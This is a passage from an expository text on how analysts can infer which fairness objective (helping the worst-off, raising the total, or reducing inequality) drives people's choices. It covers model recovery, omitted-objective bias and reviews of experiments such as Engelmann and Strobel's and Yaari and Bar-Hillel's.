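An existing variant raises $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$ to the power $1 + \rho$. This keeps $\alpha$ meaningful at the maximin end, where the function becomes the lower of $x_1/\alpha$ and $x_2/(1-\alpha)$, but at the other end $\alpha$ disappears and the function becomes the plain total, $x_1 + x_2$. Inukai and colleagues prove that no power of the form $a\rho + b$ gives the standard function in all three important cases, when $\rho$ approaches −1, 0 and infinity. The power would have to equal 1 at both $\rho = -1$ and $\rho = 0$, and so be constant,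 but the maximin end needs a power that grows with $\rho$.

They solve this by using the standard function when $\rho$ is negative and the variant when it is positive. The parameter $\rho$ still has no effect when $\alpha$ is 1, which they accept because a completely selfish person does not respond to the cost of giving. They also dispute the usual view among economists that $\rho$ measures a trade-off between equality and efficiency. In their version, $\alpha$ runs from selfishness through equal treatment to generosity, and a rescaled $\rho$ separately measures concern for efficiency.

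Robson and Bone compared five CES functions, fitting each to 30 decisions per person and testing it on another 15. The standard function had one parameter for inequality aversion. The others added one of the following or combined them all:

- a separate parameter for inequality among the other people
- a parameter for whether the chooser considers the total or the average that others receive
- a minimum amount that everyone should get

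No function was best for everybody. A minimum amount and a high $\rho$ can both lead someone to protect the worst-off person, so which one the behavior is attributed to depends on the function the analyst chose for that participant.

### Leaving an objective out

An objective that is missing from the model can still influence the results, because the fit passes its effect to whatever is correlated with it. Suppose a person's choices depend on objectives 1 and 2, but the model contains only objective 1. When choices are close to random, the fitted value is approximately

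$$\hat\theta_1 \approx \theta_1 + \theta_2\, \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(F_1, F_2)}{\operatorname{Var}(F_1)}$$

where the covariance and variance use differences between options in the same choice set. For equality and the minimum in the four-drink question, the fraction is 0.76. If an analyst leaves out maximin, each unit of influence that the minimum has on a nearly random manager appears as about 0.76 units of inequality aversion.

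The effect is also large for consistent choosers. If inequality aversion were the only candidate objective, a manager who cares only about the minimum, with a scale of 10, would get a $\theta$ of 5.8 on it. With enough answers, a significance test would reject a true value of zero, and the analyst might report a strong dislike of inequality in someone who has none.

The error would show in the manager's answers to this question, because the fitted model predicts that the manager will choose (3, 4), the most equal drink, 46 per cent of the time, but the manager chooses it less than 2 per cent of the time. If every question were like (6, 6) against (4, 10), the wrong model would fit perfectly.

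When the missing objective conflicts with the one in the model, the covariance is negative and the bias goes the other way. If a manager values both the minimum and the total, but the model leaves out maxsum and the questions trade one off against the other, the manager will seem to care less about the minimum than they do.

### Comparing hundreds of candidate functions

Stanley and colleagues tried to avoid omissions by considering 526 utility functions, which they built by switching 17 features on or off. The features included concern for the other player, dislike of being behind (envy), dislike of being ahead (guilt), and priority for the lower payoff. Students took turns choosing between two divisions of points and predicting one another's choices. Each payoff was a random whole number from 1 to 5, so the 625 possible questions included many conflicts between motives.

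Their Bayesian model of prediction describes someone who starts with a prior over another person's weights and updates it after each choice. If one choice could mean that the other player is generous or merely dislikes being ahead, both explanations keep some probability. In a separate experiment, 83 people predicted the choices of four computer players with fixed motives. The model fitted their predictions better than did over 15,000 alternatives in which people sort others into a few types. Those comparisons involved only two motives, self-interest and concern for the other player, so they do not show how well the method works with more motives.

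The best-scoring of the 526 functions had seven parameters: weights on the chooser's payoff, the other player's payoff, envy and guilt, plus three exponents. The researchers scored functions by the *Bayesian information criterion* (BIC), which penalizes poor fit and each parameter, so lower scores are better. Removing concern for the other player raised the score by about 442 points, and merging envy with guilt raised it by about 233. They treat a difference of 10 as decisive. They think simpler functions combine several motives in one term, so that generosity, for example, is mistaken for a dislike of inequality.

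The scores overstate the case for the larger function because they penalize only seven parameters, when each student had a separate set of seven, for a total of 511. The *Akaike information criterion* is a similar score with a penalty of only 2 points per parameter. If it counted every student's parameters, the best four-parameter function would beat the seven-parameter one by about 170 points. With BIC's larger penalty, functions with two or three parameters would score best. The best two-parameter function includes concern for the other player but no inequality terms, while the best three-parameter function includes inequality terms but no concern for the other player. How the score penalizes parameters can therefore determine which motive appears to explain the students' choices.

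One function may not suit everyone either. When the researchers allowed two functions and assigned each student to the one that fit better, 37 of the 73 students were assigned to a function that measures payoffs as gains or losses from the midpoint of 3. Overall fit improved only slightly, from about 95 per cent of the possible improvement over chance with the best single function to 98 per cent with two.

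Even a function that includes every motive can have terms that overlap exactly. This happens in a linear function with separate weights for self-interest, altruism, envy and guilt. The chooser's shortfall (envy) minus the chooser's lead (guilt) always equals the other player's payoff minus the chooser's own, so different sets of the four weights can predict exactly the same choices. Stanley and colleagues say that splitting inequality into envy and guilt makes those weights identifiable alongside self-interest and altruism, but this is not true of a linear function.

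| | Own payoff | Other's payoff | Envy | Guilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First description | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.26 |
| Second description | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0 |

The first row is close to the average weights the researchers report, and it suggests a self-interested person who feels guilty about being ahead. The second suggests a more generous person who is prone to envy and feels no guilt. Without exponents, the two rows give every option the same score. For example, if the chooser gets 5 and the other player gets 3, both scores are 3.03.

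The exponents in the winning function break this exact equivalence, so one kind of description can fit the data better than another. But the exponents were hard to recover in simulations, with correlations of 0.37 to 0.67 between true and fitted values. The finding that guilt outweighs envy, which reverses the usual result, therefore depends on poorly estimated exponents.

The researchers checked that finding by comparing an envious chooser with a guilty one, both without exponents. The guilty one fitted better when they assumed high self-interest and low altruism, and the envious one when they assumed the opposite. The overlap would produce this pattern, because an envious chooser makes the same choices as a guiltier one with more self-interest and less altruism. A Bayesian observer who used the linear function would have the same problem. The relative probability of two such descriptions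 would stay at its prior value, however many choices the observer watched.

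## Testing an attribution and reporting what stays uncertain

An analyst can test an attribution by running the whole analysis on simulated people whose objectives the analyst has chosen, which makes wrong attributions easy to spot. If the method often gets the objective wrong in simulation, its results for real people deserve little confidence.

1. Take the exact choice sets that the real participants see.
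2. Simulate many people who follow each candidate objective and make about as many mistakes as real people do.
3. Fit the simulated answers with the same model, constraints and software settings as the real ones.
4. Tabulate which objective the analysis credits for each kind of person.
5. Repeat with people who mix objectives, and with more and less noise.

Psychologists call this *model recovery* when checking which of several models produced the choices, and *parameter recovery* when checking whether the fitted weights match the ones in the simulation. Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, recommend doing both before drawing strong conclusions from a fit. They add that when recovery is poor, the cause is often a bug in the code.

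### A confusion table for three questions

Three questions separate the four objectives: (6, 6) or (4, 10); (4, 4) or (5, 9); and (12, 2) or (9, 8). They are simple enough to work out by hand. Suppose each answer has a 10 per cent chance of being a slip, and the analyst credits an objective only when all three answers match it.

A maxsum chooser should pick (4, 10), (5, 9) and (9, 8), and does so with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.729. A slip on only the third question gives the maximax answers, with probability 0.081. A slip on only the first gives the maximin answers, also with probability 0.081. Slips on only the first and second give the inequality-averse answers, with probability 0.009. The remaining 0.100 is the probability of answers that match no objective. The other rows are calculated the same way.

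| Objective the person follows | Maximax credited | Maxsum credited | Maximin credited | Inequality aversion credited | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximax | **0.729** | 0.081 | 0.009 | 0.001 | 0.180 |
| Maxsum | 0.081 | **0.729** | 0.081 | 0.009 | 0.100 |
| Maximin | 0.009 | 0.081 | **0.729** | 0.081 | 0.100 |
| Inequality aversion | 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.081 | **0.729** | 0.180 |
| Answers at random | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.500 |

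The last row is a useful addition, because some participants do press buttons at random. Half of them will appear to have an objective.

Repeating a question reduces the errors that depend on it. If the analyst asks the third question five times and takes the majority answer, that answer is wrong only when the person slips at least three times, which happens 0.9 per cent of the time. The chance of mistaking a maxsum chooser for a maximax one then falls from 8.1 to 0.7 per cent. The chance of mistaking them for a maximin chooser rises from 8.1 to 8.9 per cent, because that error comes from a slip on the first question, and fewer of the people who make that slip now also get the third question wrong. Asking all three questions five times would identify 97 per cent of people correctly, provided the slips are independent. Someone who misunderstands a question, or remembers an earlier answer and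 repeats it, will make the same mistake each time.

### From the result back to the person

Each row of the table starts from a known objective. With real data, the analyst has only the answers and must infer the objective from them, which means reading down a column. If the four objectives are equally common and nobody answers at random, an attribution to maxsum is correct 81 per cent of the time (0.729 divided by the column's total of 0.900), and an attribution to maximax is correct 89 per cent of the time.

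Wilson and Collins call the table of these reversed probabilities the *inversion matrix*, and show how far it can differ from the original. They simulated five models of how people learn which of two slot machines pays more often. The random-responding model always fit best when it had generated the data. But when it fit best, it had generated the data only 54 per cent of the time, presumably because noisy learners also looked random. The most complex model fit best only 30 per cent of the time when it had generated the data, but when it did fit best, it had generated the data 97 per cent of the time. *The value of confidence*, a study of how people learn without feedback, includes both calculations, based on 250 simulated datasets for every combination of parameter settings.

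The reversed probabilities also depend on how common each objective is. Suppose that in a group of 100 people, 60 follow maxsum, 20 follow maximin, 20 are inequality-averse and none follow maximax. With 10 per cent slips, the analysis will on average label 46 people as maxsum, 21 as maximin, 17 as inequality-averse and 5 as maximax, and leave 12 unclassified. All five maximax labels are wrong. An analyst can estimate the true counts from the reported ones, but this corrects only the group's totals and doesn't show which people are mislabelled.

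### Realistic noise and mixed motives

Assuming a constant slip rate is convenient, but it probably makes the design look better than it is. In a softmax model, people slip more often when the options are close in value. Suppose a maximin manager slips 10 per cent of the time on the first question, where the minimums differ by 2. The odds of a correct answer are then 9 to 1, so each unit of difference multiplies the odds by 3. On the second question the minimums differ by only 1, so the odds are 3 to 1 and the manager slips a quarter of the time. On the third they differ by 6, and the manager almost never slips.

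This manager's answers match maximin 67 per cent of the time and inequality aversion 22 per cent of the time, instead of the 8 per cent in the table. Asking the second question five times would only reduce its error to about 10 per cent. A version with a larger difference in the minimum, such as a choice between (4, 4) and (7, 13), would help more.

How well an analysis separates models depends on the noise in the simulation. When Wilson and Collins raised the scale of their simulated learners, making their choices less noisy, the models became much easier to tell apart. They recommend simulating with parameter values in the range that real participants show. Modeling habits that are of no interest in themselves can also help. In another of their simulations, the simulated participants slightly preferred one side of the screen, and fits that included this preference recovered the other parameters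 much better than fits that ignored it.

Mixtures cause a different kind of error. A manager who gives equal weight to the minimum and the total, in raw utilities, is indifferent between (6, 6) and (4, 10), since both score 9. If this manager slips 10 per cent of the time on the other two questions, the analysis attributes the choices to maxsum 40.5 per cent of the time and to maximin just as often. Both attributions are wrong, because the table has no column for a mixture. Repeating the first question would help, because an indifferent manager splits five answers three to two about 62 per cent of the time, while someone who follows a single objective with 10 per cent slips does so about 8 per cent of the time.

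People may also switch between objectives instead of blending them. Davis-Stober and Brown (2011), in *A shift in strategy or "error"?*, developed a method that compares a single strategy with errors against a probability distribution over several strategies. Suppose a manager tosses a coin before each of the three questions to decide whether to follow maximax or maximin, and makes no errors. The answers match maximax, maxsum and maximin a quarter of the time each, so the analysis will sometimes attribute the answers to maxsum, which the manager never used. The other quarter of the time, the manager picks (6, 6), (5, 9) and (12, 2), a combination that no fixed weighting favours. People who follow one objective but err on 10 per cent of questions give that combination at most 8 per cent of the time, so seeing it often is a sign of switching.

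### Recovering the weights

When the analysis estimates weights instead of sorting people into types, the analyst simulates choices from known weights and compares the fitted weights with the known ones. Suppose a manager's true weights, in raw utilities, are 1 on the minimum and 0 on keeping the gap between guests small. The manager answers each of two questions 100 times. The table gives the approximate standard errors of the fitted weights, calculated from the Fisher information, for a good pair of questions and a poor one.

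| Questions | Error in weight on minimum | Error in weight on small gap | Correlation between the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 6) or (4, 10); (4, 4) or (5, 9) | 0.13 | 0.04 | −0.23 |
| (6, 6) or (4, 10); (7, 7) or (4, 12) | 1.9 | 0.66 | −0.998 |

With the poor pair, a fitted weight of 3 or −1 on the minimum would not be surprising, even though the true weight is 1. The weights are only weakly identified. Spektor and Kellen (2018), in *The relative merit of empirical priors in non-identifiable and sloppy models*, call the property these weights lack recoverability.

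The last column matters as much as the errors. With the poor pair, whenever a fit overstates the weight on the minimum, it understates the weight on a small gap by a matching amount. Wilson and Collins advise plotting the recovered weights against each other to check for this kind of correlation. If the simulated weights were uncorrelated but the recovered weights are correlated, the fitting created the correlation. A researcher who skipped this check and found the same pattern in real participants might report that people who care more about the worst-off care less about inequality.

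Successful recovery shows only that the method works in the best case, because real people are unlikely to follow any of the candidate formulas exactly. Good recovery therefore supports an attribution only modestly, though poor recovery is a strong reason to doubt it.

### Which held-out choices can test an attribution

Testing a model on held-out answers from the same pool of questions, as in the drink study, does little to separate objectives that agree on most of those questions. Suppose maximin and inequality aversion favour the same drink in 95 of every 100 questions, and a manager who follows maximin chooses the other drink by mistake 10 per cent of the time. Maximin then correctly predicts 90 per cent of the held-out answers and inequality aversion 86 per cent, where guessing would get 50 per cent. An analyst who tested only inequality aversion would think the result confirmed that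 objective. If the analyst tested both, the comparison would still rest on very few answers, since a held-out set of 20 questions would contain on average just one on which the objectives disagree.

When maximin and inequality aversion predict different answers, maximin is right 90 per cent of the time and inequality aversion 10 per cent. The majority of five such answers matches the right objective more than 99 per cent of the time. The analyst should therefore test an attribution on questions like (4, 4) or (5, 9), and write down what each objective predicts before looking at the answers.

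More data does not necessarily solve the problem. In *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, Avitan and Golan (2025) studied 20 neural networks that process images. Once an analyst reweights and mixes a network's internal features to fit human answers, those features can predict which of three pictures people will call the odd one out. Avitan and Golan fitted every network to 4.5 million human answers, then used each one to generate artificial answers as inconsistent as real people's. They then refitted all 20 networks to each set of artificial answers and checked which network best predicted held-out answers about new images.

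The network that had generated the data came first less than 20 per cent of the time with a few thousand training answers, and less than 80 per cent of the time with 4.2 million. The errors were systematic, with one network repeatedly coming first on data that others had generated. Allowing every network the same number of adjustable weights did not help. Limiting how freely the features could change made the networks easier to tell apart but worse at predicting people's answers. Picture features are very different from fairness objectives, and the exact percentages depend on the 20 networks, but in general, the more freely a wrong model can adjust, the better it imitates the right one on familiar questions. Avitan and Golan suggest, among other remedies, choosing images on which the networks disagree.

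A model can predict choices better than its rival and still fail to reproduce the behaviour that matters. Wilson and Collins describe an example from Stefano Palminteri and colleagues, in which a simulated learner had to change its choice when a good option turned bad. A model that repeated earlier choices fitted the data better than one that responded to wins and losses, because the learner also tended to repeat its choices. But the better-fitting model did not use rewards, so it never switched when the researchers simulated it. The equivalent check for a fairness model is to simulate it with its fitted weights and see whether it chooses (4, 4) over (5, 9) about as often as the participants did.

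### Reporting what the choices leave open

Suppose a manager has answered (6, 6) or (4, 10) 100 times and picked (6, 6) 73 times. The analyst divides each objective by its best value in the set, fixes the scale at 1, and allows only maximin and inequality aversion, with no negative weights. The data then support the following 95 per cent interval for the difference between the two drinks' scores:

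$$0.55 \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{3}\, w_{\text{maximin}} + \tfrac{9}{49}\, w_{\text{equality}} \;\le\; 1.44$$

Considered separately, the maximin weight could be between 0 and 4.3, and the equality weight between 0 and 7.8. The data rule out both weights being zero, because the manager would then pick (6, 6) half the time. They also rule out both weights being at their upper ends, because the manager would then pick (6, 6) about 95 per cent of the time. One weight can be small only if the other is large. Separate ranges hide this, and because both include zero, a reader might wrongly conclude that neither objective matters. A report should therefore give the joint range, either as a formula or as a plot of one weight against the other.

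We can estimate the combined effect of the two objectives much more precisely than either weight. Adding the weights would mean little because the objectives have different units, but their effects on the score can be added. Together, they multiply the odds of choosing (6, 6) by between 1.7 and 4.2. The manager tends to prefer a drink that is both better for the worse-off guest and more equal, but we cannot tell from the answers which of these features is responsible. The figure applies only to questions where both objectives favor the same drink, unlike the choice between (5, 5) and (6, 12).

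Intervals from a single model leave out uncertainty about the model itself, so the analyst should refit with other reasonable choices, such as a different measure of inequality, raw instead of rescaled utilities, or an additional objective, and report which findings still hold. Engelmann and Strobel's weight on the minimum held up under a change of this kind, but their weight on the total did not.

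Readers also need to know how well the questions could tell the objectives apart. Broomell, Sloman, Blaha and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting Model Comparison Requires Understanding Model-Stimulus Relationships*, recommend that researchers disclose how they selected their questions and report how well those questions distinguish the models. Jekel and colleagues likewise suggest publishing a diagnosticity score for each selected question. For fairness objectives, a good start would be to report the number of questions on which each pair of objectives predicts different choices. In the three-question design, maximax and inequality aversion differ on all three questions, but maximin and inequality aversion differ on only one. From those counts, readers would know which attributions to treat with more caution.

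### Acting before the question is settled

Someone who has to act on a manager's behalf doesn't always need to know the manager's objective. They can often keep every weighting that the data allow and check which option ranks highest under each. In the example, (7, 7) ranks above (5, 11) under all the weightings, so the ambiguity doesn't affect that choice.

When the weightings disagree, one can compare each option's possible loss, which is how far its score could fall below the best available score. Suppose the drinks on offer are (10, 10), (12, 24) and (11, 14). For simplicity, this example uses only the weightings that fit the observed 73 per cent exactly, which run from a weight of 3 on maximin alone to a weight of 5.44 on inequality aversion alone. A loss of 1 equals the strength of the manager's preference for (6, 6) over (4, 10), which is the same under both explanations.

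| Drink | Loss if only maximin matters | Loss if only equality matters | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 10) | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| (12, 24) | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| (11, 14) | 0.25 | 0.08 | **0.25** |

The drink (11, 14) is not the best under either explanation, but it has the smallest worst-case loss. Allowing mixtures of the two objectives does not change this, because a drink's largest loss always occurs at one end of the range. Decision theorists call the rule of choosing the option with the smallest worst-case loss *minimax regret*.

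The main objection to the rule is that it ignores how likely each explanation is. If the analyst had good reason to think that maximin was 90 per cent likely, (12, 24) would have the lowest expected loss, at 0.06, compared with 0.23 for (11, 14). But the choices fit both explanations equally well, so that reason would have to come from other evidence, such as what the manager has said or how similar people behave. The rule also considers only the objectives on the analyst's list, which here leaves out maxsum. A manager who cared about the total would have a strong reason to prefer (12, 24), which gives the guests 36 between them, over (11, 14), which gives them 25.

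The other approach is to ask the manager another question, ideally one for which the remaining explanations predict different answers. This manager is inconsistent, so a single answer is weak evidence, even for the choice between (5, 5) and (6, 12), where the chance of picking (5, 5) is 38 per cent under one model and 65 per cent under the other. If the two explanations were equally likely beforehand, (11, 14) would still have the lowest expected loss after one answer, whichever drink the manager picked.

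Twenty answers are more useful. Suppose the analyst serves (10, 10) if the manager picks (5, 5) at least 11 times, and (12, 24) otherwise. The expected loss is about 0.04 if only maximin matters and 0.08 if only equality does. Serving (11, 14) without asking gives a loss of 0.25 in the first case and about 0.08 in the second. Twenty questions are too many to ask before one round of drinks, but they are a small burden if the answers will guide thousands of later decisions.

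## Experiments that set the worst-off, the total and equality against each other

Since the 1980s, economists and psychologists have run many experiments in which helping the worst-off, raising the total and reducing inequality require different choices. Some researchers conclude that people care most about the worst-off, others the total or equality. They disagree partly because the experiments offer different options, so objectives that conflict in one experiment favor the same option in another.

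### Dividing money among three people

Engelmann and Strobel began by comparing two theories of inequality aversion. In Fehr and Schmidt's theory, people dislike every gap between their own payoff and someone else's. In Gary Bolton and Axel Ockenfels's theory, people want their own share of the total to be close to an equal share, and don't mind how the others divide the rest. Suppose someone gets 10 marks while two other people get 19 and 1. That person has exactly a third of the total, so they wouldn't mind the inequality under Bolton and Ockenfels's theory, but they would dislike both gaps under Fehr and Schmidt's.

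The participants were first-year economics and business students in Berlin. Each chose once among three divisions of money. In most games the chooser got the same amount in every division, which removed self-interest as a motive. The table shows eight of the eleven main games, with payoffs in German marks and the chooser's payoff in the middle. The last four columns show which option each objective or theory favours.

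| Game | A | B | C | Chose A, B, C (%) | Total | Minimum | Fehr-Schmidt | Bolton-Ockenfels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 8.2, 5.6, 4.6 | 8.8, 5.6, 3.6 | 9.4, 5.6, 2.6 | 84, 10, 6 | A | A | A | C |
| E | 9.4, 6.4, 2.6 | 8.4, 6.4, 3.2 | 7.4, 6.4, 3.8 | 40, 24, 37 | A | C | C | A |
| Fx | 17, 10, 9 | 18, 10, 5 | 19, 10, 1 | 87, 7, 7 | A | A | A | C |
| Ex | 21, 12, 3 | 17, 12, 4 | 13, 12, 5 | 40, 17, 43 | A | C | C | A |
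| N | 16, 8, 5 | 13, 8, 3 | 10, 8, 1 | 70, 27, 3 | A | A | C | B |
| R | 11, 12, 2 | 8, 12, 3 | 5, 12, 4 | 27, 20, 53 | A | C | A | A |
| P | 14, 4, 5 | 11, 4, 6 | 8, 4, 7 | 60, 7, 33 | A | tie | C | C |
| Ey | 21, 9, 3 | 17, 9, 4 | 13, 9, 5 | 40, 23, 37 | A | C | C | C |

Games F and E had 68 participants each, and the others had 30. In F, one option had the highest total, the highest minimum and the smallest gaps, and 84 per cent chose it. In E, a different option had the highest total, and only 37 per cent chose the one with the highest minimum and the smallest gaps. Across the two games, 60 per cent chose as Fehr and Schmidt's theory predicts, and 23 per cent chose as Bolton and Ockenfels's predicts.

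Engelmann and Strobel argue that Fehr and Schmidt's theory came out ahead only because its favoured option was also the maximin option. In game N, the theory and maximin favour different options. Choosing C instead of A takes six marks from the richest person and four from the poorest. Fehr and Schmidt assume that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead, so their theory favours C, but only one student in 30 chose it.

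Games R and P can also be usefully compared. In both, giving person 3 one more mark costs person 1 three marks. In R, person 3 is the worst-off, and 53 per cent chose the option that gives person 3 the most. In P, the chooser is the worst-off whichever option they choose, and only 33 per cent chose the option that gives person 3 the most. Fehr and Schmidt's theory predicts that this option would be chosen more often in P than in R.

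Leaving the minimum out of the softmax model raised the odds ratio for avoiding inequality from 1.007 to 1.35, so the inequality term was capturing the effect of the omitted objective.

These results count against Fehr and Schmidt's formula more than against equality in general. Their formula measures only the gaps between the chooser and other people. By that measure, A is the most equal option in game R, but C brings the other two people much closer together and has a lower Gini coefficient (0.254, compared with 0.267 for A). In all eleven games, the option with the lowest Gini coefficient also has the highest minimum, or ties for it. The experiment therefore cannot separate concern for the worst-off from concern for relative equality among all three people.

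Small costs to the chooser made little difference. In a version of game N where A paid the chooser 7 marks and C paid 9, 77 per cent still chose A, giving up 22 per cent of the most they could have earned. The students who did not choose A in game N may not dislike inequality. Engelmann and Strobel note that fewer students chose an option the lower its total and minimum were, which is the pattern ordinary mistakes would produce.

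### Economics students and everyone else

In *The Role of Equality and Efficiency in Social Preferences*, Fehr, Naef and Schmidt (2005) suspected that the Berlin results had more to do with who took part. Economics students chose their subject and learn early on that a high total is desirable. The researchers repeated games Ey and P in Munich and Zurich with several kinds of participants. In both games, A has the highest total and C has the smallest gaps.

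| Group | People | Ey: chose A | Ey: chose C | P: chose A | P: chose C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin, economics | 30 per game | 40% | 37% | 60% | 33% |
| Munich, economics | 109 | 66% | 23% | 58% | 28% |
| Zurich, economics | 58 | 53% | 31% | 53% | 31% |
| Munich, other subjects | 83 | 27% | 58% | 25% | 54% |
| Zurich, college students | 36 | – | – | 22% | 56% |
| Zurich, law and medical students and bank staff | 162 | 38% | 48% | 33% | 52% |

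Most economists chose the highest total, while about half or more of the people in the other groups chose the most equal division. The bank staff, who had no college education, chose much as the law and medical students did, so the difference is not between students and working people.

The table also provides a test of maximin, because option C raises the minimum from 3 to 5 in Ey, but no option changes it in P. If concern for the minimum had driven the non-economists in Ey, fewer of them should have chosen C in P, but they chose it about equally often in both. The comparison isn't perfect, because helping person 3 takes four units from person 1 in Ey and only three in P. That smaller loss may have kept C as popular in P even without the maximin motive.

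Fehr and colleagues call game P a clean test of inequality aversion against concern for the total. It does separate those two, but there are other reasons to choose C. A competitive person would choose it because it lowers the payoffs of the people who are ahead. So would someone who wants to help the poorer of the two strangers, since C raises that person's payoff from 5 to 7. Engelmann and Strobel (2007), in *Preferences over Income Distributions*, calculate that this person must weight the poorer stranger at least three times as heavily as the richer one, which is a strong priority for the poor but involves no dislike of inequality.

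Fehr and colleagues also criticise the Berlin softmax model because its results depend on which term the analyst drops. The model can't include the total, own payoff and both inequality terms together, because an exact equation links them. Fehr and colleagues report that dropping the term for being ahead makes the total insignificant, while dropping the total makes own payoff and the term for being behind highly significant. They conclude that one could equally well use the Berlin data to argue that the total is irrelevant.

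This objection is right about the total but supports inequality aversion less than it seems to. When the total is dropped by substituting the equation into the published fit, the odds ratio for avoiding being behind becomes 0.82. A value below 1 means that students tended to choose options in which richer people were further ahead of them, the opposite of what Fehr and Schmidt's theory predicts.

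Fehr and colleagues also object that the model describes an average person. A third of the Berlin students chose the most equal division in game P, and they point out that even a minority who dislike inequality can change the outcome when people interact, for example by punishing those who take too much.

The *American Economic Review* published the criticism and a reply by Engelmann and Strobel in 2006. In their 2007 survey, Engelmann and Strobel accept that the total may matter less to non-economists than their results suggested. But they point out that Charness and Rabin found strong support for a mixture of maximin and maxsum in Berkeley sessions without economics students. They add that the Berlin students were only in their second or third week of classes, so any difference must have come from who chooses economics rather than from what the course teaches.

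### Paying for equality with everyone's money

Herreiner and Puppe (2007), in *Distributing Indivisible Goods Fairly*, gave a questionnaire to law students and to economics students at two stages of their studies. In one comparison, which resembled the choice between (4, 4) and (5, 9), respondents reportedly preferred payoffs of (45, 45, 45) to (48, 60, 52). The preferred option is better only on equality, since the other gives both the worst-off person and the group as a whole more.

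Choosing equality here lowered the worst-off person's payoff by only 3, from 48 to 45, and made the division perfectly equal. Engelmann and Strobel suspect that perfectly equal divisions have a special appeal. They cite a bargaining experiment in which replacing an exactly equal offer with a nearly equal one made people propose unfair divisions more often and reject them less often. A preference for (45, 45, 45) may therefore not extend to (44, 45, 46).

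Dividing goods instead of money adds another criterion, which Herreiner and Puppe also tested. A division is *envy-free* if nobody would rather have someone else's bundle. Two divisions can have the same payoffs even though only one is envy-free, because payoffs measure how much people value their own goods, not how much they would value other people's.

Experiments with real money suggest that fewer people will destroy value for equality. In one by James Andreoni and John Miller, described in Engelmann and Strobel's survey, participants could lower the value of the tokens that they and another person held. This shrank the gap between the two but also lowered the total and the minimum. When participants held fewer tokens than the other person, 22 per cent lowered the value, compared with 6 per cent when they held more. The 6 per cent may be the rate of mistakes, because the same share lowered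 the value when both people held the same number and there was no gap to close. The people who gave up money for equality were mostly those who were behind, which looks more like envy than a general dislike of inequality.

Alexander Kritikos and Friedel Bolle let participants either take 20 marks and leave the other person 10, or take 10 and leave the other person 40. The minimum is 10 either way. Fifty-eight per cent chose the second division, which halved their own payoff, tripled the gap and raised the total by 20 marks. They may have cared about the total or just about the other person. These motives can't be told apart if the chooser's own payoff is weighted separately, because the rest of the total is the other person's payoff.

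Experiments with larger groups reveal a weakness in maximin. James Cox and Vjollca Sadiraj ran two four-person games in which choosing the highest minimum, or the highest total when the minimum was constant, was very costly for the second-poorest person. Only a small minority made that choice. Engelmann and Strobel found the same tendency in five-person games on the internet. In a three-person game, someone who gives the most weight to the poorest person and somewhat less to each richer person can easily be mistaken for a maximin chooser.

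### Needs and tastes

Changing how a problem is described can matter as much as changing its payoffs. Yaari and Bar-Hillel (1984), in *On Dividing Justly*, asked people to divide 12 grapefruit and 12 avocados between two men, Jones and Smith. In one version, the fruit mattered only as a source of a vitamin. Jones's body extracted 100 milligrams from each grapefruit and nothing from avocados, while Smith's extracted 50 milligrams from either fruit.

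| Jones gets | Smith gets | Vitamin for Jones and Smith | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 grapefruit, 6 avocados | 6 grapefruit, 6 avocados | 600, 600 | 1,200 |
| 8 grapefruit | 4 grapefruit, 12 avocados | 800, 800 | 1,600 |
| 12 grapefruit | 12 avocados | 1,200, 600 | 1,800 |

The middle division has the highest minimum, and 82 per cent chose it. In another version, the numbers described how much each man liked the fruit, as shown by what he would pay for it. Only 28 per cent then chose the same division.

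The design separates maximin from maximizing the total and from dividing the fruit equally, but not from equality of benefit, because the maximin division gives both men exactly 800. Someone who cared only about equality would be indifferent between 600 each and 800 each, so even a slight preference for more vitamins would lead them to choose the maximin division.

The numerical options are the same in both versions, so no fixed set of weights on the minimum, the total and equality can explain both results. Either the weights depend on what the numbers measure, or people don't think a strong taste for grapefruit should count as utility when judging fairness. A fitted weight on the minimum is therefore specific to a kind of benefit as well as to a kind of person. The utilities in the drink study, for example, are closer to tastes than to needs.

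### Choices that agree and mouse movements that may not

Ueshima and Kameda tried to tell maximin and equality apart using problems where both favoured the same option. Their 36 students chose that option over the one with the higher total 73 per cent of the time. This shows that the students cared about more than the total, but only the sizes of the differences between the options can separate maximin from equality.

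The researchers compared their minimum-based and variance-based models with a *Bayes factor*, the ratio of the probabilities of the observed choices under the two models, each averaged over that model's possible parameter values. The choices were 65 times as probable under the minimum-based model.

A ratio of 65 is strong evidence by the usual standards, but it comes from 1,728 choices. It equals about 4.2 log-units, or 0.0024 per choice. On average, the better model gave each observed choice a probability only about a quarter of one per cent higher than the other did. This fits the correlation of 0.91 between the two models' estimates for individual students. The models are interchangeable for almost any practical prediction about problems like these.

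The comparison also depends on how the researchers measured inequality. The screen showed students each option's Gini coefficient, labelled "Variance", but the losing model used the actual variance of the payoffs. A model that used the Gini coefficient might have done better or worse. Ueshima and Kameda report that the result held with different assumptions about the parameters, but that doesn't address the choice of inequality measure.

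Mouse-tracking adds information about what happens before the choice. Students moved the cursor from the bottom of the screen to a button at the top left or top right. The average choice took about two seconds. Ueshima and Kameda divided each movement into 101 steps and estimated, at each step, how far a larger difference in the minimum or in the Gini coefficient moved the cursor towards the more equal option.

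The minimum began to affect the cursor at step 29, a little over half a second into an average trial, and inequality began to affect it at step 54, after about one second. From about step 25 onwards, the minimum affected it more strongly than inequality did, except for a stretch in the middle. The researchers conclude that people attend to the worst-off almost at once and to inequality later.

The odd pull towards the *less* equal option appeared between about steps 30 and 40, just after the minimum first had an effect. Ueshima and Kameda suspect that this pull is a by-product of the correlation between the two measures. The correlation may also have exaggerated the early pull of the minimum, but at only 0.49 it is unlikely to account for all of it.

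A simpler possible explanation for the timing is that the minimum was easier to read. A difference of 420 yen is easier to see than a difference of 0.2 in a Gini coefficient, so students may have taken in the minimum sooner whether or not they cared about it more. Showing the inequality of each option in a form that people can read as quickly as an amount in yen, such as a pair of bars, would test this.

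### Attention to the worst-off

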